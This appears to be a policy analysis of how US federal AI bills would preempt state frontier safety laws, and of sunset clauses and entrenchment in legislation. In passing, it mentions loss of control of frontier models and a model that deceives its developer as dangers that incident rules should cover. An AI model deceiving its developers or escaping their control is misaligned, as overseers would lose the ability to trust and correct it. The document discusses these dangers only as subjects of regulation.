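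The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on its statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the statement's central claim, that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

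EPIC's objection is strong. An agency can displace state law only within the power Congress gave it, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's statement that its drug approvals blocked state lawsuits. The FTC's theory also fits frontier safety laws poorly. Trump's order had asked the FTC to address state laws that make AI systems alter truthful outputs, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not require such changes.

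Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's work or the FTC's theory as something to watch for.

Federal pressure can work without legal force, however. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that used the same 10^26 threshold as California's and required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a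 primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Only Congress can settle the matter by express preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt, the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). The lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the preemption, warning that the technology industry would use it to challenge state measures in court.

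The sponsors then narrowed it. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, displaces state law only on the catastrophic-risk subjects it regulates. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

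| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate |

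The bill goes further than the state laws. Licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Any loss of control of a frontier model would be reportable, even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not. On this point, replacing California's incident rule with the bill's would protect the public more.

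### What section 9 would displace

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

The bill does not define "new." The word could mean obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, in which case the existing California, New York and Illinois laws would survive. It could also mean any obligation beyond those in the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the broader reading, since it names those three laws as the clause's targets. The ban on enforcing state laws, as well as adopting them, also supports it. But a court would start from the statute's words, and companies and states would probably litigate the meaning of "new" for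 years. Congress could avoid that by naming the laws it means to displace or giving a cut-off date.

The clause also covers more companies than the duties do, most clearly on incident reporting. Only developers with models above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to the federal government, but states could not require reports from anyone who builds or trains an AI model. A developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have no AI-specific duty to report to either the federal government or a state. If the Commerce Department raised the threshold to 10^27, which the bill would allow, the same would be true of a developer at 5 × 10^26. States have a better argument on disclosure and audits, because the clause covers those only in connection with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models.

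Timing creates another gap. Section 9 would apply on enactment because it has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and get their first audits. Assessments of very large developers would start even later, a year after the department licensed the first assessor able to do them. In the meantime, California could lose its power to enforce the frameworks that SB 53 already requires. Congress could prevent this by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement begins.

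Four savings clauses limit the damage. They let states keep:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on the use of AI by businesses and individuals, as long as these put no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors;
- rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI.

Whistleblower protection would probably survive as well, because the clause covers disclosure by developers, not by their employees. Its survival matters because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, as ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects.

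All three displaced areas concern information. A state ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one New York dropped, would not require any disclosure, audit or report, and neither would the emergency shutdown power that California's experts recommended in November. The bill makes its own suspension procedure exclusive, but only for federal officials. The clause may therefore displace a state requirement that developers publish a document but leave the state able to stop a model, which is probably not what the sponsors intended. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal procedure. The car manufacturer in *Geier* won even though the statute in that case also had a savings clause. A state licence would be more likely to be displaced than a ban, because the auditing area expressly includes outside approval as a condition of release.

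### Turning the ceiling into a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would convert section 9(b) into "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the bill. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues add, again citing Politico, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The July bill was still in committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

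The outcome then depends on who decides whether a state law is more protective, and how they compare the laws. California's SB 53 and the July bill show how hard that comparison could be.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Federal |
| Reporting a loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | In every case | Federal |
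| Yearly compliance audit | No | Yes | Federal |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | California |
| Test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | More than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Depends on the company |

A court that compared the laws as wholes might find California's weaker and displace all of it, including its whistleblower protection, which the federal bill lacks. That protection would survive if the court compared the laws provision by provision. Neither law's coverage is stricter for every company. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would face the heavier duties only under the federal bill, while a company with $600 million in yearly revenue but only $400 million in AI spending would face them only under California's law. A state rule may also merely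 equal the federal one, as with New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's yearly audit. If the federal rule displaced an equal state rule, the state could no longer enforce its own. Under the July bill, a state attorney general could sue under the federal law instead, but would have to stand aside once the US attorney general sued.

Congress has used different methods in privacy law to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. Under the federal rules for medical records, stricter state laws survive. A regulation defines "more stringent" with a list of criteria for comparing individual provisions, which courts apply. For financial privacy, Congress had an agency decide whether a state law gives greater protection, on its own initiative or when somebody petitions it.

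An agency could decide within months, for the whole country, whether a state law survives under a federal floor. But under the present administration, its officials would answer to the president who set up a task force against state AI laws. Courts are more independent, but they are slower and may disagree with one another. A floor would be safest if the statute required comparing state and federal law provision by provision, kept state provisions that are at least as strong as the federal ones, and presumed a state law valid until a court finds otherwise. Companies could reasonably object that this presumption might bind them for years to a law that turns out to be void.

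EPIC's president, Alan Butler, said at a debate on December 1 that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct contradictions between state and federal law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This would avoid most of the problem, because states would have little reason to add to the federal law and nobody would have to rank state and federal protections.

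### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws in the same three areas as section 9(b) and leave child-safety and civil rights laws in place. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it offers less federal protection in return. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence.

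Shakeel Hashim, writing in the newsletter Transformer, objected to both features. Bullock argued that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It is reasonable to want a court hearing first, because an official could misuse a shutdown power against a company the government dislikes, but a hearing takes time and the draft reserves the power for imminent risks.

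The draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If that includes state officials, California could not create the shutdown authority it is considering. Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A more precise clause could still prevent states from setting stricter rules, so the main questions about the new version are whether stricter state laws remain in force and what happens to them before the federal duties begin.

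### One national standard or several state experiments

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said in the December debate that the main issue is whether companies face a harmonised national approach. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. He also warned that differing definitions would burden small businesses most and that some services might leave a state because of them.

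The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so 94 percent of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, while the FRONTIER Act targets three frontier safety laws that mostly bind large companies.

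A better reason for national rules is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. The federal government also has classified intelligence and an institute that tests advanced models, and states have neither. Fiefia conceded part of this at the debate, saying that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks while states keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. That position does not fit well with his own frontier bill, though he says states have acted only because Congress has not.

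Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and there is some evidence that he is right. The FRONTIER Act uses the states' definition of a catastrophe, New York's 72-hour deadline and a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. It also avoids a gap in incident reporting that SB 53's first year exposed. By trying different laws, states can find out what an audit costs and whether it catches violations, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compare how often they happen under each law.

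Having several laws also gives some protection against a mistake by one legislature. If Congress and three states each had an independent 30 percent chance of overlooking a serious danger, the chance that all four would overlook it would be less than 1 percent. The real benefit is much smaller, because the states copied most of their definitions from one another and would tend to overlook the same things.

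A federal floor seems the better choice while the evidence is changing quickly and Congress acts slowly. The case for a ceiling would be stronger if the federal rule were demanding, already in force and easy to update. The July text is not in force or easy to update, and it may not be demanding either.

### The European Union's ceiling

The AI Act is closer to a ceiling than a floor for national rules. It is directly binding in every member state, and its preamble says that governments may not add restrictions on the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. The main exceptions let governments give workers stronger protection and set stricter limits on remote biometric identification.

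Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a national government introduce a new measure stricter than EU rules if it notifies the Commission and shows both new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that country. The Commission normally has six months to decide, and the measure is approved if it doesn't decide in time. Few AI risks would meet those conditions, since a dangerous model is rarely a problem for only one country.

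The EU adopted its ceiling on member states' rules together with a full set of duties, so it did not leave the subject unregulated, as the American moratorium would have done. But the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, and it is unclear how far member states may fill the gap with their own rules before December 2027.

### What a state drafter can do

A state cannot block express preemption by Congress, but it can limit how much of its law is lost. It can include a *severability clause*, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if one part is invalidated. The clause works only if the remaining parts can function alone. California's courts ask whether those parts are grammatically and functionally separate from the invalid part, and whether legislators would have wanted them without it. For example, if an audit law only requires auditors to check a company's framework,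 and a federal statute voids the duty to have one, the auditors have nothing to check. Whistleblower protection is more likely to survive if it has its own definitions and penalties.

Using federal definitions in a state law weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, and makes a conflict with federal law less likely. SB 53 lets the state accept some federal incident reports in place of its own. But a state that automatically adopts every change to a federal definition also adopts any later weakening. If the Commerce Department raised its compute threshold tenfold, the state's threshold would rise on the same day. To avoid this, the drafter can copy the federal definition as it stood on a stated date and have a state body review each later change.

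States could also put protections in general law, because the FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that do not target AI developers. A requirement that every large company report serious cyberattacks would be more likely to survive than one that applied only to AI developers, but it would not cover dangers specific to AI, such as a model that deceives its developer. States could also buy AI systems only from developers that accept independent audits. This condition would affect only companies that want the state's business, and it would have to remain a genuine purchasing rule to fall under the savings clause.

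A state does not have to repeal a law that Congress preempts. The law normally remains in the state's code without effect, and the state can enforce it again if Congress later removes the preemption. To prepare for that, legislators can suspend the affected duties only for as long as federal law preempts them, and have the state keep reviewing the law's definitions in the meantime.

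## Choosing between an expiry date and a permanent law

A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. If a federal law that displaced state duties had a sunset clause, those duties would come back into force on that date. A review clause is milder, because the law stays in force however long the review takes.

### How an expiry date changes the bargaining

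To repeal a permanent federal law, opponents must pass a bill through both chambers and then win the president's signature or override a veto. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters must get a renewal through those same steps, and opponents only have to block it at one of them.

An expiry date can weaken a rule even when the rule is renewed. For example, a law might stand at 6 on a scale of strictness from 0 (no duty at all) to 10, while a senator whose vote is necessary for any new bill wants it at 2. As long as the law is permanent, the senator cannot lower it, because colleagues who like it at 6 will block any cut. Once the law is about to expire, the alternative to renewal is 0. That is only two points from what the senator wants, so the senator will refuse any renewal stricter than 4, which is also two points away. The supporters have to give up a third of the protection, even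 though there is no new evidence and no election has changed who holds office.

Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends on which permanent policy would apply if the temporary one expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. Most AI safety duties have no permanent policy beneath them, so their opponents would get what they want if the duties expired.

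An expiry date also gives legislators power over the agency before the date arrives. According to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, state legislatures use sunset reviews to make their veto credible and to influence an agency's agenda. A later, hostile majority can use this power as easily as the majority that passed the law, a danger Shepsle warned of in close legislative control generally. An AI regulator that needs renewal every three years has good reason not to annoy legislators who could block its renewal.

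### Whether legislatures learn from expiry dates

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, made the best-known case for laws that expire, and thought it strongest for newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about a risk when they first act on it. A temporary law lets them gather experience before they commit to a permanent one, and then requires them to reconsider it. It should also be easier to pass, because opponents who fear a permanent mistake may accept a trial. Frontier AI is a good example of such a risk. Adler and Walker (2020) also worry that agencies keep applying old statutes to problems Congress never considered. They favour regular reauthorisation so that Congress has to revisit the powers it has delegated.

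In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that much learning takes place. She argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. She had argued in earlier work on tax law that expiring provisions let legislators collect contributions from the same beneficiaries repeatedly. In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation of Timing Rules*, Fagan and Faure (2012) find this argument convincing for tax but think she applies it too broadly.

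An expiry date is riskier for a safety rule than for a tax break. Companies lobby to renew a tax break they benefit from, but they save money when a safety duty lapses, so the best-organised group has a reason to oppose renewal.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study of American states that he wrote with a colleague. It found that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Otherwise, the expiry dates become symbolic. The study measured economic gains, not safety, but its finding creates a dilemma for safety rules. Legislators will review a law seriously only if it might really lapse, but allowing that risk means some useful laws will be lost.

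### The odds of surviving twelve years

Small differences in the yearly odds add up. The table compares a three-year law that has an 80 percent chance of being renewed each time it expires with a permanent law that has a 2 percent chance of being repealed each year.

| | Three-year law | Permanent law |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force after 3 years | 80% | 94% |
| After 6 years | 64% | 89% |
| After 9 years | 51% | 83% |
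| After 12 years | 41% | 78% |
| Average years in force, out of 12 | 8.9 | 10.8 |

The three-year law would need a 94 percent chance at each renewal to do as well after twelve years. But the table assumes that each renewal is independent of the earlier ones. If 80 of every 100 such laws had secure support and were always renewed, while the other 20 never were, 80 would survive instead of 41. The real number is probably somewhere in between, since a law that has been renewed three times has usually gained some supporters.

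The comparison also leaves out the chance of passing the law. If a permanent version has a 40 percent chance of passing and a three-year version 60 percent, the three-year version gives more protection on average (5.3 years against 4.3) but is less likely to be in force after twelve years (25 percent against 31 percent). A drafter who expects the worst danger soon should therefore be more willing to accept an expiry date than one who expects it in ten years. Survival is also only valuable if the duty works, since a useless permanent duty has the same 78 percent chance of still costing companies money after twelve years.

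Is 2 percent a realistic chance of repeal? Political scientists have studied how long American laws last, but they counted different events.

| Study | What it followed | What counted as an ending or change |
|---|---|---|
| Ragusa, *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) | Landmark federal laws, 1951 to 2006 | Repeal |
| Berry, Burden and Howell, *After Enactment* (2010) | Federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 | The end of the programme |
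| Maltzman and Shipan, *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) | Major federal laws | Later amendment, in either direction |

None of these designs gives a yearly repeal rate for a regulatory duty on a few companies. Domestic programmes mostly hand out money, so their recipients defend them, and an amendment may strengthen a law rather than weaken it. The 2 percent rate is therefore an assumption, but the permanent law keeps its advantage in the table unless the yearly chance of repeal exceeds about 7 percent.

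The assumption of a steady rate is more doubtful. Berry, Burden and Howell found that a programme was more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had shifted since the programme was created. So the risk stays low for years and jumps after certain elections. It can also be high at the start, as in Colorado, where the legislature replaced its permanent AI Act within two years.

### Four laws that reached their expiry dates

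The programme that protected American chemical plants against terrorists lapsed although almost nobody in Congress opposed it. It required about 3,200 high-risk plants to assess their security and improve it. Congress created it in 2006 to last three years, then for several years extended it through budget bills. The chemical industry's trade association asked for renewal, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. The Senate had no time for its ordinary procedure, and Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill by unanimous consent, so the programme ended on July 28. Inspectors could no longer enter plants to enforce the rules, and the government stopped checking workers' names against its terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme.

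Supporters of the federal ban on assault weapons accepted a ten-year limit in 1994 to get it through a closely divided House. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as an amendment to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on an extension, and the ban expired that September. The expiry date had given Congress a chance to reconsider the ban, but the evidence was unclear and did not decide the outcome. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, thought its effects were likely to be small at best, but also that it was too early to judge because the law had exempted the millions of large magazines already in circulation.

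Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite strong objections from civil liberties groups in both parties. Congress also renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a related power over business records, several times after 2001, but used its expiry in 2015 to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed two years earlier. The power lapsed in March 2020, after the National Security Agency had given up the phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection. President Trump threatened to veto a bill to restore the power.

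Section 702 probably survived because powerful officials used it every day and would have lost it overnight, so congressional leaders found time to renew it. Section 215 lost that kind of defender and then lapsed. Popularity does not explain these outcomes, because the chemical programme had far more support in the House than Section 702 ever did. Four cases that are well known partly for their drama cannot prove that powerful users make the difference, but this explanation also fits Oh's argument that renewal depends on how badly key people would fare without it.

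AI transparency duties look more like the chemical programme. If they lapsed, no official would lose a tool they use every day, the public would gradually learn less, and developers would save some money.

### The House draft and the bill that replaced it

Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an article accompanying their June 2026 draft that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports. Much of the draft, including the audits, the transparency duties and the freeze on state laws, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Broadband Breakfast article suggests that the sponsors chose three years instead of ten, and paired the freeze with duties, to make the trade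 politically workable.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have left little time to learn anything. If Congress had enacted it on January 1, 2027, the main dates would have been as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Last day for large developers to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors; first report to Congress due |
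| January 1, 2029 | Second report due, with about a year of audits to draw on |
| January 1, 2030 | Transparency duties end unless renewed |

Congress would have received one report based on a full year of evidence, with twelve months to act on it. The draft also set separate three-year limits on the federal AI centre that was to license the auditors and on the Commerce Department's power to write regulations under the transparency section. If Congress had renewed the audits but overlooked the centre, nobody would have been left to license the auditors.

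If Congress had done nothing by 2030, the federal duties and the freeze on state laws would both have ended, and states could have enforced their own laws again. That makes the draft less dangerous than one in which only the safety duties expire. Companies that wanted to avoid fifty sets of state rules would have had to ask for a renewal, and supporters of the federal duties could have insisted on keeping those duties in return.

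Congress might renew only the freeze on state laws and let the safety duties expire. In 1998 it imposed a three-year ban on states taxing internet access, which it extended repeatedly and made permanent in 2016. A drafter can reduce this risk by putting the duties and the freeze in one clause with one expiry date, although a later Congress could still separate them.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, dropped the expiry dates. The U.S. House of Representatives' text puts no end date on the audits, the transparency duties or the ban on stricter state rules. The only measures that lapse are emergency orders against particular models. In its announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" but does not explain the change. Some people seem not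 to have noticed it. In December, Keith reported that Fiefia, the Utah representative, was still criticising the bill for limiting state power for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His complaint applies more strongly to the July text, which restricts states with no end date, as ARI objected that month.

Under the July text, the federal duties would stay in force if Congress did nothing, which would be a gain for safety. But the ceiling on state rules would also stay, and models below the compute threshold would remain exempt, since the Commerce Department would have no power to lower the threshold. Large developers would still have to comply, so inaction would most clearly benefit developers of capable models that need less compute.

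King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill is flexible enough because it leaves technical judgements to licensed assessors instead of setting detailed standards in the statute. This helps when safety techniques change, but it doesn't extend the rules to developers whom the thresholds leave out.

### Alternatives to ending the whole rule

A drafter who wants legislators to look again can put the deadline on something other than the rule itself.

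| Design | If nobody acts | Who has to win a vote or a decision | What happens to a mistaken duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rule expires | There is no rule | Supporters of the rule | It ends on schedule |
| Review without expiry | The rule continues | Anyone who wants a change | It stays until the legislature acts |
| Only exemptions expire | The full duty applies | Whoever wants the exemption | It may spread to companies that had escaped it |
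| A stricter default | A stricter duty begins | Whoever wants less protection | It may get worse |

Requiring regular reviews without an expiry date is the safest choice for a duty that probably works, but legislators can ignore the results, as California's can when the Department of Technology reports on SB 53. The chemical programme had enough support to continue but lapsed because no vote was held. A law could therefore make a modest improvement by requiring each chamber to vote on the review's recommendations within, say, 90 days. If the vote failed, the old rule would stay in force.

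If only the exemptions to a law expire, those who want less protection have to make the case for renewing them. The EU does this in its rules on hazardous substances in electronics, which ban lead, mercury and several other materials. Manufacturers can get exemptions for uses that have no good substitute, usually for up to five years, and must apply for renewal 18 months before the exemption ends. But an exemption stays in force until the Commission decides on the application, so some have lasted years past their expiry dates. The AI Act could use the same idea to limit the protection lost by postponing its duties for high-risk systems. It could set a final compliance date for every such system sold before the duties start, as it already does for those intended for public authorities.

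A federal ceiling on state rules is also a kind of exemption, and Congress has put an end date on one before. In 1996, it overrode several kinds of state credit-reporting law until January 1, 2004. Lenders wanted to keep the ceiling, and Congress made it permanent in December 2003, in a law that also gave consumers free yearly credit reports and new protection against identity theft. For the FRONTIER Act, this suggests pairing permanent federal duties with a ceiling that expires after three or four years. Developers would then have to return to Congress to renew the ceiling, and members could ask for a lower compute threshold or better incident reporting in exchange. Companies would object that they cannot plan around a ceiling that may expire. That is a fair concern, though they would know the date years ahead.

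The strongest device is a default that becomes stricter if officials miss a deadline. In 1984 Congress, tired of late regulations on hazardous waste, told the EPA to set treatment standards in stages. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies would no longer be allowed to bury the remaining wastes on land. This gave the waste industry a reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA met the deadline. On the earlier scale of strictness, the senator who wanted 2 would vote for 6 if the default were 10.

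A harsh default can take effect even when hardly anyone wants it. In 2011 Congress created automatic spending cuts that both parties considered crude, expecting the threat to make them agree on something better. They did not agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. An AI law that banned new frontier models unless an agency finished its testing rules on time could do great damage, even if the agency was late only because it was short of staff. A milder default, such as an extra outside test before each release, would still give companies a reason to want the rules finished and would do much less damage if they were late.

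Expiry still suits some measures. An order to stop one company's model is based on evidence gathered in a hurry and costs that company a great deal, so it should lapse unless an official justifies it again within weeks. For ordinary duties, a drafter may have to accept a sunset clause to get the law passed. If so, the first term should be long enough to include at least two full years of reports, and the law should let the duties continue for six months or a year after the expiry date if either chamber has passed a renewal. The chemical programme would have qualified for that extension, because one chamber passed a renewal three days before it expired.

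## Binding later legislatures

A law with no expiry date lasts only until a later legislature repeals it. In the United States and Britain, an ordinary majority can normally repeal a law even if it was written to be permanent. A few legal forms make repeal harder, but they protect mistaken rules as much as sound ones.

### The rule against binding successors

The British version of the rule rests on the sovereignty of Parliament. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, reasoned that a sovereign legislature has no superior on earth, and that an earlier Parliament would be a superior if its laws could bind the present one. American courts adopted the same rule. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court upheld the Ohio legislature's decision to move a county seat from Canfield, where an earlier legislature had "permanently established" it. The Court reasoned that every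 legislature has the same power over such public matters as its predecessors had.

If two statutes conflict, courts apply the later one, even if it never mentions the earlier. Lawyers call this implied repeal, and a British court limited it in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer, had sold bananas by the pound in breach of metric rules made under the European Communities Act 1972. He argued that a 1985 statute permitting imperial measures had impliedly repealed part of the 1972 Act. Lord Justice Laws disagreed, holding that a "constitutional statute", such as the 1972 Act or the Human Rights Act 1998, is repealed only if Parliament makes its intention to do so unmistakable.

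That only prevents accidental repeal. Parliament expressly repealed the 1972 Act by ordinary majorities when Britain left the European Union. An AI safety law would probably not qualify, because Lord Justice Laws reserved the category for statutes that shape the general relationship between citizen and state or change the scope of fundamental rights. The US Congress has put clauses in several statutes requiring any repeal to be express, but the Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress can override such a clause even by implication.

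Britain has also tried a supermajority requirement. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 allowed the House of Commons to call an early election if two-thirds of its members agreed. In 2019, the government fell short of two-thirds three times, then got Parliament to pass a short Act setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority.

### An argument for letting statutes bind

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the rule against binding later legislatures should be abandoned. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds vote can repeal the ban. They first argue that such a law is possible. A simple majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban, but the statute can prevent this by also requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the requirement. A later majority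 might instead leave the ban in place and order the park police to concentrate on litter. Posner and Vermeule reply that people try to evade constitutions and tax laws in the same way, and that courts can judge such schemes by their substance.

They also argue that nothing in the US Constitution forbids entrenchment. A rule letting each legislature bind its successors would treat all legislatures equally, so the principle that they have equal authority doesn't rule it out. Sunset clauses are widely accepted, yet they also restrict a later legislature, which must act to keep an expiring law.

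One benefit they list is that lenders might charge a government less interest if a future majority could not easily refuse to repay. Another is that politicians could settle a contentious question and move on to other business. An AI developer would likewise have more reason to build an expensive security system if it expected the requirement to last.

Finally, Posner and Vermeule argue that earlier legislatures constrain later ones anyway. If a city replaces a park's smooth paths with gravel, a later majority that wants bicycles has to pay for new paths, and nobody considers this a violation of its rights. They see no important difference between changing the physical conditions a later majority inherits and changing the voting rules. Levinson and Sachs (2015) also question the case for policing only formal entrenchment, because institutions and interest groups can protect a policy as effectively.

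The gravel comparison goes too far. A majority that wants bicycles badly enough can pave the path, but 60 percent of legislators can't repeal the entrenched ban without more votes, however strongly they want to.

Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that Posner and Vermeule's case is incoherent because they call a contrary later statute illegal but take no position on whether courts should enforce the earlier one against it. If judges apply the repeal, companies will stop complying, and the entrenching clause will only let people accuse legislators of breaking the law. Sterk also warns of unfairness between generations and of abuse by special interests. On special interests, Posner and Vermeule had replied that lobbyists might pay more for an entrenched deal but would then spend less on defending it. That does little for the people who have to live with the deal. If Congress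 could entrench statutes, supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws could have asked for a two-thirds requirement as well.

Roberts and Chemerinsky also replied to the two professors in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Chemerinsky had already argued against one form of entrenchment in a 1997 article with Catherine Fisk on the Senate's debate rules. They objected that a self-protecting rule undermines popular sovereignty and keeps a legislature from adapting to current circumstances. The second objection is more serious for AI law.

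The Senate rules were Posner and Vermeule's best contemporary example. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, and the rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them by the procedure the rules set out. In 2002, Posner and Vermeule could say that later Senates had obeyed. Simple majorities have since voted to reinterpret the 60-vote rule so that it no longer applies to nominations, in 2013 for most offices and in 2017 for the Supreme Court. The requirement still applies to ordinary legislation, probably because each party expects to be in the minority again.

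A legislature can use milder internal rules to slow a repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) mentions compulsory hearings and limits on when members may introduce a bill, and notes that nobody thinks all such rules are unlawful. A legislature passing an AI statute could also adopt a chamber rule requiring a public hearing and a published risk assessment before any vote to loosen the statute. The majority could usually waive the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

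### Routes that put a rule above the legislature

Reliable protection needs a source of authority other than the legislature that might want to repeal the rule.

| Route | What it takes to adopt | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| State constitution, in California | Two-thirds of each chamber or about 875,000 signatures, then a statewide vote | The same |
| California initiative statute | About 547,000 signatures, then a statewide vote | A statewide vote, or whatever easier procedure the initiative allows |
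| Interstate compact | Matching laws in each state, usually with the consent of Congress | Withdrawal on the compact's terms, or an act of Congress |
| US treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | For domestic law, a later federal statute |

Congress can override all four, so none of them prevents federal preemption. An amendment to the federal Constitution could prevent it, but that requires the approval of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, far more agreement than any AI rule has now.

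State constitutional provisions can hold for more than a century. Since 1895, New York's constitution has required that the state's forest preserve be "forever kept as wild forest lands". An exception needs the approval of two separately elected legislatures and then of the voters. In November 2025, New Yorkers across the state had to vote on sports facilities at a single mountain. The protection has worked, but the process is too slow to keep a technical AI threshold up to date.

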